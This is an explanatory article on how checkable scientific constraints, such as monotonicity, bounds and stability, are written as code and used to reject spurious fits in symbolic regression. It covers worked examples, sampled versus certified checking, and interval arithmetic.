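# Checkable scientific constraints on learned models and the problem of spurious fits

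## Why a good fit can be a wrong model

A checkable scientific constraint is a statement about a natural or engineered system that is precise enough for a computer program to test on a model of that system. For example, a cup of coffee on a table never becomes colder than the room. Scientists and engineers use such constraints because a model can match measurements closely and still describe something impossible. The danger is greatest when a program generates the model, since most such programs rank candidate models mainly by how well they match the data.

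### Fitting a model and measuring its error

Fitting a model means choosing its form, its constants or both so that its outputs come close to a set of measurements. The mismatch that remains on those same measurements is the training error. Extrapolation error is the mismatch on inputs outside the conditions that the measurements cover; machine-learning papers usually call it out-of-distribution (OOD) error. Researchers often express both as a normalised mean squared error, or NMSE:

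NMSE = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a measured value, ŷᵢ is the model's output for the same input, and ȳ is the mean of the measured values. An NMSE of 0 is a perfect fit, and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Many papers instead report R², which is 1 − NMSE and has a maximum of 1 and no minimum.

Suppose that a surface has many sites to which a dissolved substance can bind. Let x be the concentration of the substance and y the share of sites that it occupies, and let the true law be y = x/(1 + x). A laboratory takes five readings with small errors:

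| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True y | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Reading | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Exactly one polynomial of degree four or lower passes through all five readings:

y = 1.0475x − 0.72375x² + 0.2325x³ − 0.02625x⁴

The quartic's training error is zero. The true law misses four of the readings slightly because they contain noise, and its NMSE on the readings is about 0.008. A program that ranks models by training error alone therefore ranks the quartic above the true law. But the quartic peaks at about 0.83 near x = 3.55 and then falls, crossing zero near x = 4.9. At x = 6 it gives −3.57, while the true value is 0.857.

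A chemist could reject this quartic without further measurement. The share of full sites, y, must be 0 when no substance is present, never fall as x grows (monotonicity), stay between 0 and 1, and approach 1 at very high concentrations. The quartic satisfies only the first condition. It violates monotonicity, leaves the range from 0 to 1, and heads towards minus infinity.

NMSE needs care outside the measured range because it divides by the spread of the true values there. At x = 5 and x = 6 the true outputs are 0.833 and 0.857, so the spread is very small. A constant guess of 0.8 is close to both but still has an NMSE of about 15 on these two points, compared with about 73,000 for the quartic. A large extrapolation NMSE can therefore come from a very wrong prediction or from a modest error where the curve is flat.

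### Symbolic regression and the limits of simplicity

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data, choosing both the formula's structure and its constants. Ordinary regression fixes the structure in advance, for example as a straight line, and adjusts only the constants. A symbolic regression program builds formulas from variables, numbers, arithmetic and functions such as exponentials and sines. Many programs use artificial evolution. They create random formulas, score them, discard the weak ones, and alter or recombine the rest over many generations. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) traces automated equation-finding back to early artificial intelligence systems such as BACON, and credits John Koza with popularising the evolutionary approach in the 1990s. PySR is a widely used modern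 program of this type.

These programs usually weigh accuracy against complexity, which is the standard defence against curves like the quartic. A preference for short formulas favours x/(1 + x) over a polynomial with four fitted coefficients, but it does not solve the problem. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) fitted polynomials to the first 35 minutes of data from Newton's law of cooling and chose among them with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises every extra constant. The selected polynomial matched those 35 minutes well but then predicted temperatures below that of the room. A formula from PySR followed the law more closely at later times.

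PySR can fail in the same way. In *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression*, Fall and Gaba (2026) gave it fifty noisy points from a quadratic curve, with x between −2 and 2. PySR returns a list of formulas that trade accuracy against length and selects one as the default. Here the default was a short formula, exp(x − 2.146) − 1.808, with an R² of 0.82 on the training data but −43 between x = 3 and x = 5. At x = 5 it gives about 15.5, while the quadratic gives 2.9. A longer formula on the same list, a sine multiplied by a linear term, had an R² of 0.98 on the training data and 0.48 outside it.

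In this run, a stricter limit on training error would have ruled out the exponential, so the example is milder than the quartic. But Fall found the same pattern in 49 of 100 runs on SRBench, a public collection of test problems. In each of those runs, PySR's list included at least one formula that extrapolated disastrously and one that extrapolated acceptably.

*AutoSR* (2026) notes in its introduction that infinitely many functions pass through the same finite set of points. Cleverer scoring cannot remove this difficulty, because choosing between those functions requires something other than the points.

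### Priors, constraints and checkers

A candidate model is any formula or neural network, with its constants filled in, that a person or program proposes to describe the data. Scientists often already know something about the system they are modeling. Here, a prior is a statement about the system that someone holds on grounds other than the candidate model's fit. For example, "growth is zero when biomass is zero" is a prior about a population of bacteria.

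A constraint is a prior in mathematical form, with a stated range of inputs and a tolerance. For the binding example, the prior "more substance never empties sites" could become f(b) ≥ f(a) − 0.001 whenever 0 ≤ a < b ≤ 10. The range matters because a formula may behave well up to x = 10 and badly at x = 50. The tolerance allows for rounding and for deviations too small to matter. A checker is a program that reports whether a candidate model meets the constraints, in its simplest form with a yes or no.

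*AutoSR* lists consistent units, monotonicity and a known value at a boundary among the requirements that a program can enforce. But expectations about causes or plausible mechanisms are much harder to write into a formula or a score.

A checker also cannot replace the data. The curve y = x/(100 + x) starts at zero, never falls, stays between 0 and 1 and approaches 1. It meets all four conditions of the binding example, but its NMSE on the five readings is about 4.3, far worse than that of a constant. Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2020), in *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge*, found such trivial solutions in practice, with some formulas satisfying every constraint perfectly but fitting the measurements poorly.

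### Spurious fits and three separate faults

A spurious fit is a candidate model that has low error on the data and contradicts the principles governing the system. The quartic is one. It is also an extreme case, because it combines three faults that discussions of the subject often run together:

- **Overfitting noise:** the model reproduces measurement errors as if they were part of the law.
- **Wrong extrapolation:** the model's predictions go astray outside the measured conditions.
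- **Breaking a known principle:** the model contradicts something that scientists know about the system.

Each can occur without the others, as a few more curves for the binding data show. The "plateau curve" in the table joins the values 0, 0.53 and 0.64 with straight lines, rises to 0.775 at x = 3, stays there until x = 4 and then follows 1 − 1.125/(1 + x).

| Candidate | NMSE on the readings | Output at x = 6 | Conditions broken |
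|---|---|---|---|
| True law, x/(1 + x) | 0.008 | 0.857 | none |
| Quartic | 0 | −3.57 | monotonicity, bounds, limit |
| Plateau curve | 0.0001 | 0.839 | none |
| 0.78(1 − e^(−1.1x)) | 0.009 | 0.779 | limit |
| x/(1 + x) + 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.867 | zero at x = 0; upper bound beyond x = 99 |

The plateau curve overfits. It follows the noise far more closely than the true law does, but it never falls, and its value at x = 6 is nearly right. The exponential curve fits about as well as the true law and has no suspicious wiggles, but it levels off at 0.78, so at x = 20 it is wrong by 0.17. A chemist who knows the limit will reject it, but someone who knows only that the output starts at zero, never falls and stays between 0 and 1 has no reason to. For that person, the curve's only fault is that it extrapolates badly. The last curve is never more than 0.01 from the truth, yet it predicts that some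 sites are filled when no substance is present. Whether such a small violation matters depends on the use. In a population simulation, a growth term that is slightly positive at zero would create organisms from nothing.

Overfitting, wrong extrapolation and violated scientific principles need different remedies. More readings, or less noisy ones, reduce overfitting. Measurements at higher concentrations expose wrong extrapolation, if the laboratory can make them. A checker detects only violations of a principle, so it catches the other two faults only when they cause such a violation.

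Experiments with a known answer show that a model can overfit and violate a physical principle at the same time. Kubalík and colleagues generated ten noisy readings of the joint resistance of two resistors in parallel, r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Swapping the resistors must not change the joint resistance, which can never exceed the resistance of either one. In fifty runs, a search guided only by training error never came near the true law. Its formulas had a median squared error of 0.0036 on the training data, while the true law had an error of 0.11 to 0.15 on comparable noisy data. The formulas also badly violated the physical conditions.

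Neural networks can also predict well without learning the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even for solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces and used symbolic regression to find a formula for the forces it produced. The formula was nonsensical and changed depending on which solar systems were studied. This is evidence about how the network generalises to a new task, but it does not show that its orbit predictions broke a law of physics.

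A model with such faults may still be useful. Kahlmeyer and colleagues note that engineers often need only reliable predictions inside a well-defined range, and a flexible curve with no physical meaning can be enough for that. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, adds that unexplained formulas have been valuable to science, such as Balmer's formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen, which came before quantum mechanics. But King points out that a model may predict well because it captures a real cause, a stable correlation or an accident of the training data, and that tests on more data of the same kind may not distinguish these cases.

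### A new name for an older problem

*Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) named this problem the "Pseudo-Equation Trap" and proposed PG-SR, a method that checks candidate formulas against priors during the search. In the paper's illustration, a wrong curve that passes through noisy points is accepted, while a curve close to the truth is rejected because it doesn't fit the noise.

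The formal definition of a pseudo-equation is narrower than the name suggests. A function qualifies if its training error is near zero and its expected error is large, and the large expected error is taken to be equivalent to a violation of scientific principles. Expected error is the average error on new data from the same source, so this definition describes overfitting. The curve x/(1 + x) + 0.01 has a small expected error but still violates a principle. It is a spurious fit under the plain-language definition, which is low error together with a contradiction of known principles.

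Combining fit with prior knowledge is a considerably older idea. King describes work by Sašo Džeroski and colleagues, going back to the 1990s, that led to methods for building scientific knowledge and consistent units into the search for equations. In 2019 Iwo Błądek and Krzysztof Krawiec used a logic solver to test formulas against formal conditions. The following year Kubalík and colleagues treated fit to the data and fit to the constraints as two goals of equal weight. In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021), Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues rejected every formula for which they could not guarantee properties such as monotonicity. The constrained formulas behaved as required but were less accurate on both training and test data. Xiao and colleagues write that search-based methods impose constraints only implicitly, through the choice of operators and penalties on complexity,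 which fairly describes the programs they list but not these earlier ones.

Checking is still the less developed part of the field. The review *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026) divides the criteria for judging an equation into accuracy, conciseness and physical consistency, and calls the assessment of physical consistency underexplored. Benchmark results in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also indicate that predictive fit is not a reliable sign of scientific validity.

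### Three questions

A program can test a formula against a prior only if the prior is stated precisely. A chemist understands "the output levels off", but a test must specify the range, the value and the margin. The program must also establish whether the formula meets the condition everywhere in that range or only at the points it tested.

When theory does not supply a test, one drawn from noisy data can be wrong. In the binding example, the readings fall from 0.78 to 0.77 between x = 3 and x = 4, although the true curve rises. Every curve through all five readings therefore breaks monotonicity. An analyst who took the readings at face value might conclude that the output can fall, and a rule based on that conclusion would reject the true law.

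A model can pass every test and still be wrong. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) gives a simple physical example. On a circular orbit the distance to the centre never changes, so inverse-square gravity and a linear spring can exert exactly the same force at every point. No amount of data from that orbit can distinguish them, even though gravity weakens with distance and a spring's pull grows stronger.

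*Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models* (2022) describes a subtler case from ecology. Ecologists describe how much prey a predator eats with curves much like the binding curve, and Gregor Fussmann and Bernd Blasius compared three of them in 2005. All three are smooth, start at zero, rise more and more slowly, and level off, and they look the same on a plot of feeding data. Yet in the same population model, the choice of curve can determine whether predator and prey coexist stably or their numbers oscillate widely.

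## How a scientific statement becomes a program that tests a model

No program can run the sentence "coffee never becomes colder than the room" until someone gives it a condition, an input range and a tolerance. Let T(t) be the temperature that the model gives after t minutes. The condition is then T(t) ≥ T_room. The range could be the first four hours in a room at 20 °C, with a tolerance of 0.1 °C for rounding. In Python:

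```python
def never_colder_than_room(model):
    for t in range(0, 241):               # minutes
        if not model(t) >= 20.0 - 0.1:    # degrees Celsius
            return False
    return True
```

The code depends on assumptions that are missing from the sentence. The room must stay at 20 °C. The cup needs a lid, because evaporation can keep an open cup slightly below air temperature, and the program would then reject an accurate model. The loop also checks only one moment per minute, so it misses a dip between checks.

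For a hard constraint, the program only needs to return yes or no, because the search discards every model that fails. A soft constraint lowers the score of a model that violates it, so the program must also measure the violation. Haider (2022), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III*, adds the amount by which the model's lowest output falls below the lower bound to the amount by which its highest output exceeds the upper bound. With bounds of 0 and 1 and outputs from −0.2 to 1.05, the violation is 0.25. Wu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression*, square the violation at each sampled input and take the average. Rare violations therefore have little effect on the average. For example, a violation of size 1 at one input in a thousand adds only 0.001.

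### Conditions for the main kinds of constraint

In the upper part of the table, f is the candidate's output. In the rows from "equilibrium" down to "global stability", f is the rate of change of a state x, so dx/dt = f(x). In the damping row, a(x, v) is the acceleration at position x and velocity v. The tolerance is ε.

| Constraint | Condition over the stated range |
|---|---|
| Non-negativity | f(x) ≥ 0 |
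| Bounds | l ≤ f(x) ≤ u |
| Monotonic increase in x₁ | ∂f/∂x₁ ≥ 0 |
| Convexity | f″(x) ≥ 0; with several inputs, no negative eigenvalue of the Hessian |
| Single peak at p | f′(x) ≥ 0 below p and f′(x) ≤ 0 above p |
| Limit L | f(x) within ε of L for all x beyond a chosen X |
| Finite output | f(x) is an ordinary number |
| Equilibrium at x* | f(x*) within ε of 0 |
| Local stability | f′(x*) < 0; with several variables, negative real parts for all eigenvalues of the Jacobian |
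| Global stability | a Lyapunov function falls everywhere except at x* |
| Damping | v·[a(x, v) − a(x, 0)] ≤ 0 |
| Bounded trajectories | simulated states stay within a limit R until a final time |

Shape constraints, such as bounds, monotonicity and convexity, are conditions on a function's values or derivatives. Haider derived such constraints for nine physics formulas and one artificial function. One of the nine is the relativistic energy mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), in which the benchmark treats the speed of light c as a variable. The constraint that energy rises with c is correct for the stated range, with v between 1 and 2 and c between 3 and 20. But the derivative has the same sign as 2c² − 3v², so the energy falls as c rises whenever c is less than about 1.22v. At v = 2 and c = 2.2, the constraint would reject the correct formula.

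The artificial function, 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴), has a valley at zero. Haider's constraint is that it falls for negative x and rises for positive x. Reversing the signs gives the condition for a single peak. If nobody knows where the peak is, a program can compute the outputs in order and check that, once they start to fall, they never rise again by more than the tolerance.

Convexity means that the graph never curves downwards. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. With two inputs, it has no negative eigenvalue exactly when its determinant and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) are both at least zero.

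Limits need particular care, since a program that only evaluates a formula can test it only at finite values. In the binding example, x/(1 + x) approaches 1, but at x = 50 it is still about 0.02 short. A test that required it to be within 0.01 of 1 at that point would reject the true law.

Checking that a model's output is finite matters because a non-finite value can pass other tests. A formula that divides zero by zero typically returns NaN ("not a number"), and in Python every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. A coffee test that rejected models only if T < 19.9 would therefore accept a model that returned NaN. The code above avoids this by rejecting any model whose output does not satisfy T ≥ 19.9.

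At an equilibrium x*, the rate of change f(x*) is zero. If the slope f′(x*) is negative, the rate is negative just above the equilibrium and positive just below it, so a small disturbance shrinks. With several variables, the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the rates, replaces the slope. Its eigenvalues determine how fast small disturbances grow or decay.

Global stability is a stronger property: the system returns to x* from every starting point in the range. The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892. This is a function V(x) that is zero at x*, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves:

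dV/dt = V′(x) f(x) < 0 for every x other than x*

With several variables, the gradient of V replaces V′. V behaves like the energy of a marble rolling with friction in a bowl, which falls until the marble rests at the bottom. If the state can be arbitrarily large, V must also grow without limit far from x*, because otherwise the state could keep moving away from x* while V fell. There is no general method for finding V, and failing to find one does not prove that a system is unstable.

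### A reaction-rate law worked through

One of the five tasks on which Xiao and colleagues tested PG-SR is a synthetic law for the concentration A of a chemical:

dA/dt = f(A) = −0.1899A² + 0.4598A²/(0.7498A⁴ + 1)

At equilibrium the rate is zero. If A is not zero, we can divide by A² to get 0.7498A⁴ + 1 = 0.4598/0.1899 = 2.4213, so A⁴ = 1.8955 and A = 1.173.

For the slope, write f(A) = A²h(A), where h(A) = −0.1899 + 0.4598/(0.7498A⁴ + 1). At the equilibrium h is zero, so only the term A²h′(A) remains:

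f′(A) = −4 × 0.4598 × 0.7498 × A⁵/(0.7498A⁴ + 1)² = −0.523

The equilibrium at A = 1.173 is locally stable, and a small disturbance halves in about 1.3 units of time. For positive A, h decreases steadily and crosses zero once, so A's rate of change is positive below 1.173 and negative above it. The function V = (A − 1.173)² therefore decreases over time from every positive starting point except the equilibrium. With a single variable, this Lyapunov test only requires checking the sign of the rate on each side of the equilibrium.

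Xiao and colleagues list the priors for this task in words: an equilibrium at a known concentration, global stability, a rate of at least zero when A = 0, and "mandatory nonlinearity". The tests below are one way to write these priors as code. The ranges and tolerances are illustrative, and the check for finite output is an addition to the paper's list.

```
A_eq = 1.173
grid = 0.01, 0.02, ..., 3.00

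finite output   f(A) is an ordinary number at 0, at A_eq and on the grid
equilibrium     -0.001 <= f(A_eq) <= 0.001
boundary        f(0) >= -0.000001
stability       f(A) > 0 at every grid point below A_eq - 0.005
                f(A) < 0 at every grid point above A_eq + 0.005
nonlinearity    f is more than 0.01 from its best straight-line fit somewhere
```

The true law passes, but small changes to the tests would make it fail. The rate is also zero at A = 0, because the reaction does not proceed when none of the chemical is present, so the law would fail a stability test that included A = 0. It would also fail a test that required a rate above 0.001 everywhere below the equilibrium, since the true rate is about 0.27A² near zero and stays under 0.001 until A reaches 0.06. The equilibrium tolerance also needs thought, because with a slope of −0.523, an allowance of 0.001 lets the equilibrium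 shift by about 0.002, while an allowance of 0.05 lets it shift by about 0.1.

The boundary test is a proxy for the principle that a concentration cannot be negative. For a smooth rate law, a non-negative rate at zero keeps an exact solution from becoming negative, but a simulation with large time steps can still produce negative values. At A = 3 the rate is −1.64, so a single step of two time units takes the concentration to −0.28.

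A wrong law can pass all of these tests, because they encode only some consequences of the true law and many other laws share them. The logistic curve 0.446A(1.173 − A) has the same equilibrium as the true law and the same slope there, is positive below the equilibrium and negative above it, and is nonlinear. But at A = 0.2 its rate is 0.087, about eight times the true value of 0.011.

### The priors in PG-SR

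Xiao and colleagues divide the work of writing constraints between a language model and human experts. The language model first suggests priors from a description of the problem. Experts then compare the suggestions with statistical patterns in the data and keep those that hold up. Finally, the language model turns the surviving priors into a program. In shortened form, the priors for the five tasks are:

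| Task | Priors |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* growth | zero growth at zero biomass; no growth in lethal conditions; single peak in temperature and in pH; sharper decline on the hot side |
| Stress in aluminium | almost no stress at small strain; stress rises with strain at first; softening when hot; finite output |
| Reaction rate | known equilibrium; global stability; rate of at least zero at A = 0; nonlinearity |
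| Oscillator 1 | no direct dependence on time; restoring force; damping that opposes velocity; nonlinearity; bounded trajectories |
| Oscillator 2 | direct dependence on time through a bounded driving term; stronger restoring force on one side; damping that opposes velocity; nonlinearity; bounded trajectories |

Xiao and colleagues stress that their constraints follow established principles and do not draw on the true equations, though some constraints fit that description better than others. The rule that bacteria cannot multiply where there are none fits it well. But no principle of chemistry requires a nonlinear rate, since ordinary first-order decay, dA/dt = −kA, is linear. Requiring nonlinearity is a hint about the form of one particular equation, as is excluding time from Oscillator 1. A checker enforces principles and hints in the same way, so only someone who reads the list can tell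 how much of it is scientific principle.

A sound prior can also turn into a test that the true law fails. Oscillator 1 has the acceleration

a = 0.8 sin(x) − 0.5v³ − 0.2x³ − 0.5xv − x cos(x)

The terms that depend on velocity are −0.5v³ and −0.5xv. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.5 they add up to +0.0625, which pushes the oscillator in the direction it is already moving, so a checker that required damping at every point would reject the true law. The true law also fails the strict eigenvalue test, because the eigenvalues at rest are ±0.447i, whose real parts are exactly zero. Yet small swings do die out, because the effects of the −0.5xv term cancel over a full cycle while the cubic term keeps removing energy. Xiao and colleagues report a steady decline in amplitude in the data. A suitable test for this oscillator would therefore check that the amplitude falls from one swing to the next.

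### The E. coli checker, line by line

Xiao and colleagues print a short example checker, written in Python, for the *E. coli* task. It receives five values: biomass, food concentration, temperature, pH and the growth rate that the candidate formula gives for those conditions. Because it doesn't receive the formula itself, it can test the formula only at conditions that another part of the program supplies.

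The first test rejects a candidate if biomass is exactly zero and growth exceeds 0.000001. If the data contain no row with zero biomass, the test can't reject any candidate. It also checks only for growth that is too high. The prior in the table is that growth equals zero at zero biomass, but a growth rate of −5 passes, even though it would make the population negative.

The second test requires growth below 0.000001 when the temperature is above 100 or the pH is below 1 or above 13. The optimum in this task is 37 °C, and *E. coli* stops growing before the temperature reaches 50 °C, but a candidate that predicts rapid growth at 80 °C still passes. The test has no lower limit on temperature, although cold also kills the bacteria or at least stops their growth. The test can reject a candidate only if the data include temperatures or pH values in the ranges it covers. The *E. coli* growth task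 comes from *LLM-SR* (2024), which introduced a language-model method for finding equations along with several test problems. Both papers give the growth law when they describe the dataset, but neither description gives a range for temperature or pH.

The wording of this prior also shifts on its way into code. The language model suggests that growth "must be negative" in extreme conditions. The expert replies that in the data it drops strictly to zero. The list of priors has zero or below, the accompanying text has near zero, and the code has less than 0.000001. These differences matter because the true law never gives negative growth at high temperature. Its temperature factor is

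tanh(k(T − x₀))/(1 + c(T − x_d)⁴)

which shrinks towards zero in the heat but stays positive. A literal version of "must be negative" would reject the law. The version in the code accepts it only if the remaining growth is small enough. At 60 degrees above x_d, with every other factor equal to 1, that requires c to be greater than about 0.08.

The pH factor causes more trouble:

exp(−|pH − pH_opt|) · sin²(π(pH − pH_min)/(pH_max − pH_min))

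The pH factor drops to zero at pH_min and pH_max, as intended, but the squared sine then rises again outside those limits. If the limits are 4 and 10 and the optimum is 7, the factor at pH 0.5 is about 0.0014, or 1,400 times the tolerance. With these values and the other factors near 1, the second test would reject the true law at pH 0.5. The law would pass only if the data stayed within a narrower range.

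The third test calls a function named "unimodal" on temperature and then on pH. A single-peak test needs growth rates at many temperatures, in order, with the other conditions fixed. As printed, the function receives only the temperature or the pH, so it would have to get the growth rates from somewhere else. A candidate that returns NaN also passes the first two tests, and among the five lists of priors, only the one for aluminium requires finite output.

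The printed code ends with a placeholder for further constraints, so the program Xiao and colleagues ran may close some of these gaps. A more reliable design would pass the formula itself to the checker, which could then generate its own inputs, such as zero biomass at a hundred combinations of temperature and pH.

### Constraints written without an expert

Wu and colleagues use a language model in place of the expert. Their method, EO-SR, searches for material laws, such as the formula for the energy W that a piece of rubber stores when stretched. They gave the phrase "Isotropic Hyperelasticity" to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote three things.

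The first was a change of coordinates. Let λ be the stretched length divided by the original length. For stretching in one direction, the model replaced λ with two quantities that do not depend on the viewing angle:

Ĩ₁ = λ² + 2/λ − 3 and Ĩ₂ = 2λ + 1/λ² − 3

Both inputs are zero when the rubber is at rest, but the stored energy may not be. For example, the candidate W = exp(Ĩ₁) has an energy of 1 at rest. Wu and colleagues are therefore wrong that zero inputs guarantee zero stored energy at rest without any further test. The error matters little, because stress depends on how the energy changes and a constant offset does not affect it.

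The second was a list of permitted operations, which included exponentials and powers but excluded sines and cosines because they oscillate.

The third statement, an inequality, was Drucker's stability criterion, which Wu and colleagues use to require that an additional load never do negative work as it deforms the material. The language model translated this into convexity of W as a function of Ĩ₁ and Ĩ₂, with a penalty if the determinant or trace of the Hessian is negative. But the two conditions are not equivalent. The candidate W = −Ĩ₁ passes because its Hessian is all zeros, although its energy falls as the rubber stretches and its stiffness is negative. Stretching data would quickly rule it out. Conversely, W = Ĩ₁ − 0.001Ĩ₁² fails, although its stiffness stays positive as a strip stretches to twice its length.

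In *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use expert knowledge to constrain formulas for the Reynolds stress, which describes how turbulent motion carries momentum. The stress must have positive eigenvalues, vanish at a wall, grow with the cube of the distance very close to the wall, and agree with the rate at which the flow produces turbulent energy. The program penalizes violations only in formulas that already fit reasonably well, since strict rules at the start could eliminate promising forms. Wang and colleagues call these hard constraints, and Wu and colleagues use the same term for their Hessian test, but both programs lower the score of a candidate that fails rather than discarding it.

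Wan, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, review two more arrangements. In KeplerAgent, an algorithm detects a symmetry in the data, and the system converts it into an exact constraint. In PiSR, a language model scores each formula for physical plausibility, and the score becomes part of the search objective. That score is harder to audit than a written test because it has no stated condition to inspect. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, language models generated better laws than they could reliably select, which is also some reason for caution.

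Evidence on how often language models write incorrect constraints is mostly indirect. *CMPhysBench* (2025) sorted the errors that language models made on problems in condensed-matter physics. Misapplied concepts and models were the largest group, at 66.5% of errors for GPT-4o and 51.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, while unit errors made up less than 2%. These are shares of the errors, not error rates, and newer models may do better. Misapplied concepts are harder to catch than mismatched units, which a program can detect automatically, because the resulting code runs normally but tests the wrong thing. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* that models also misuse formulas when the physical conditions change, which is relevant here because constraints, too, hold only under certain conditions.

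One easy safeguard is to run a new checker on formulas already known to satisfy or violate the constraint. In a synthetic experiment, the true law should pass at every input the checker uses, but the *E. coli* law might fail at pH 0.5. For rubber, the formulas should include some that are plainly impossible, such as W = −Ĩ₁.

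## Testing at sample points and proving over a whole range

A sampled check tests a finished candidate at some of the inputs that a constraint covers, while a certified check analyses the formula to prove that the constraint holds over the whole range. Papers on symbolic regression also call the sampled approach "optimistic" and the certified approach "pessimistic".

### Constraint samples

Kubalík and colleagues represent each constraint by a set of inputs, called constraint samples, at which the program tests it. Unlike a training sample, which pairs an input with a measured output, a constraint sample needs no measurement. The program can therefore generate any number of them, including in regions where nobody has taken a reading.

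An inequality constraint has the form g ≤ 0 and an equality constraint the form h = 0. For a function that must never fall, each sample is a pair of inputs a < b, and g = f(a) − f(b). For the symmetry of two parallel resistors, h = f(r₁, r₂) − f(r₂, r₁). The violation over n samples is

V = (1/n) · [Σ max(g, 0)² + Σ h²]

Each sample that violates its constraint adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, and a sample that meets its constraint adds no penalty. In the three test problems, the search starts with 60 to 90 random samples and draws new ones every second generation.

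The squared penalty depends heavily on how the constraint is written. In one test problem, about the force an electromagnet exerts on an iron ball, the two inputs in each monotonicity pair are less than 0.0001 metres apart. A formula with a slope of 1 in the wrong direction therefore violates g by less than 0.0001, which adds less than 0.00000001 to the sum. Missing a required output value by 0.01 adds 0.0001, more than ten thousand times as much. Kubalík and colleagues acknowledge that some constraints can dominate others in this way.

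*Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models* (Kubalík, Derner and Babuška, 2023) describes their later method, which is built on a neural network. The method adjusts the weights during training so that the constraint penalty stays in proportion to the training error. It also tests the denominator of every division in the formula on the training, validation and constraint inputs together, which is possible because the test requires no measured output.

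### How often samples miss a violation

If a violation fills a share p of the input range, then N independent random points all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ

If a model violates a constraint over 0.1% of the range, 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random will all miss the violation 37% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 points.

The same formula also applies when a test finds no violations. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (Alif and Afrin, 2026) studied neural networks that several institutions train together without sharing their data. If N random points reveal no violation, the share of points that violate the constraint is below 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 2,000 points the limit is 0.15%. A rare violation can still be large, because the bound covers only how often violations occur.

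The bound holds only if the points are independent of the model. A search that scores formulas on a fixed set of constraint samples favours formulas that behave well at those inputs, so passing there again is little evidence that a formula satisfies the constraints elsewhere. Alif and Afrin therefore drew 10,000 fresh points for the final test of each network. Testing many candidates also weakens the result. If a search produces 100 formulas that each violate a constraint on 0.1% of the range, about 37 of them will pass a fresh test with 1,000 points.

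More inputs make violations easier to miss. A violation that spans a tenth of each input's range fills a thousandth of the input box (the set of all permitted input combinations) when there are three inputs, and a millionth when there are six.

The location of the points also matters. In the networks that Alif and Afrin trained to predict income from US census data, at least one monotonicity rule failed on 26% of the input box, which covers everything the model might receive, but at only 5% of the real test points, which reflect what it usually receives. Testing only one kind of point can leave the other badly covered. On criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, networks trained with penalties only at random points in the box still broke a rule for 32% of real test records, compared with 8% when the penalty also covered training records.

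An evenly spaced grid avoids gaps larger than its spacing, but anything narrower can slip through. Consider the formula

y = x/(1 + x) + 0.000001/(x − 2.005)

with a test at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 4. The second term is never larger than 0.0002 at these 401 points. The outputs rise from each point to the next, the slope is positive at every point, and the values stay between 0 and 1 within a tolerance of 0.001. But at x = 2.005 the formula divides by zero, and close to that input its output runs off to plus and minus infinity. Random points would rarely reveal the broken bounds, which affect only about a millionth of the range. The slope is negative on about 0.15% of it, so 1,000 random slope tests would find the fault in nearly four cases out of five.

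Wu and colleagues warn that their own method, EO-SR, has the same weakness. Small regions where the energy formula curves the wrong way can persist between the sample points, a problem they call "interstitial instability". Even one such region can make a simulation of a rubber part fail.

Their remedy is to give the best formulas to a language model, which inspects their structure and favors terms that are always convex. One example is A/(B − I₁) with positive A and B, where I₁ measures how far the rubber has stretched. The second derivative of this term is 2A/(B − I₁)³, which is positive whenever I₁ is less than B, and this proves that the term is convex over that whole range. A language model can favor a formula without proving that it is convex, so the derivation still needs checking.

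When a model has several input variables, a monotonicity test must also compare points that differ only in the variable the rule concerns. Alif and Afrin show why with the function a·x₁ + b·x₂, where a and b are positive. This function always rises with x₁. But if the test compares random pairs of points that differ in both variables, the change in x₂ often outweighs the change in x₁, and the share of apparent violations approaches one half as b grows. In their experiments, networks that could not break the rule scored 0.291 on one dataset, the same as ordinary networks.

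Varying one input at a time from a single starting point is also insufficient, because the tests cover only one line per input through a much larger space. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the COMPAS data. Starting from one person's record, changing any of four features alone moved the network's prediction in the right direction, but changing several of them together moved it in the wrong direction.

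### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each input with its whole range and calculates a range for the result. The basic rules are:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- for multiplication, take the smallest and largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd
- for division, do the same with the four quotients, provided that [c, d] does not contain zero

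The calculated range includes every value the formula can take. If its lower end is at least zero, the formula is non-negative everywhere in the input range. To keep this guarantee, a program must round the lower end down and the upper end up.

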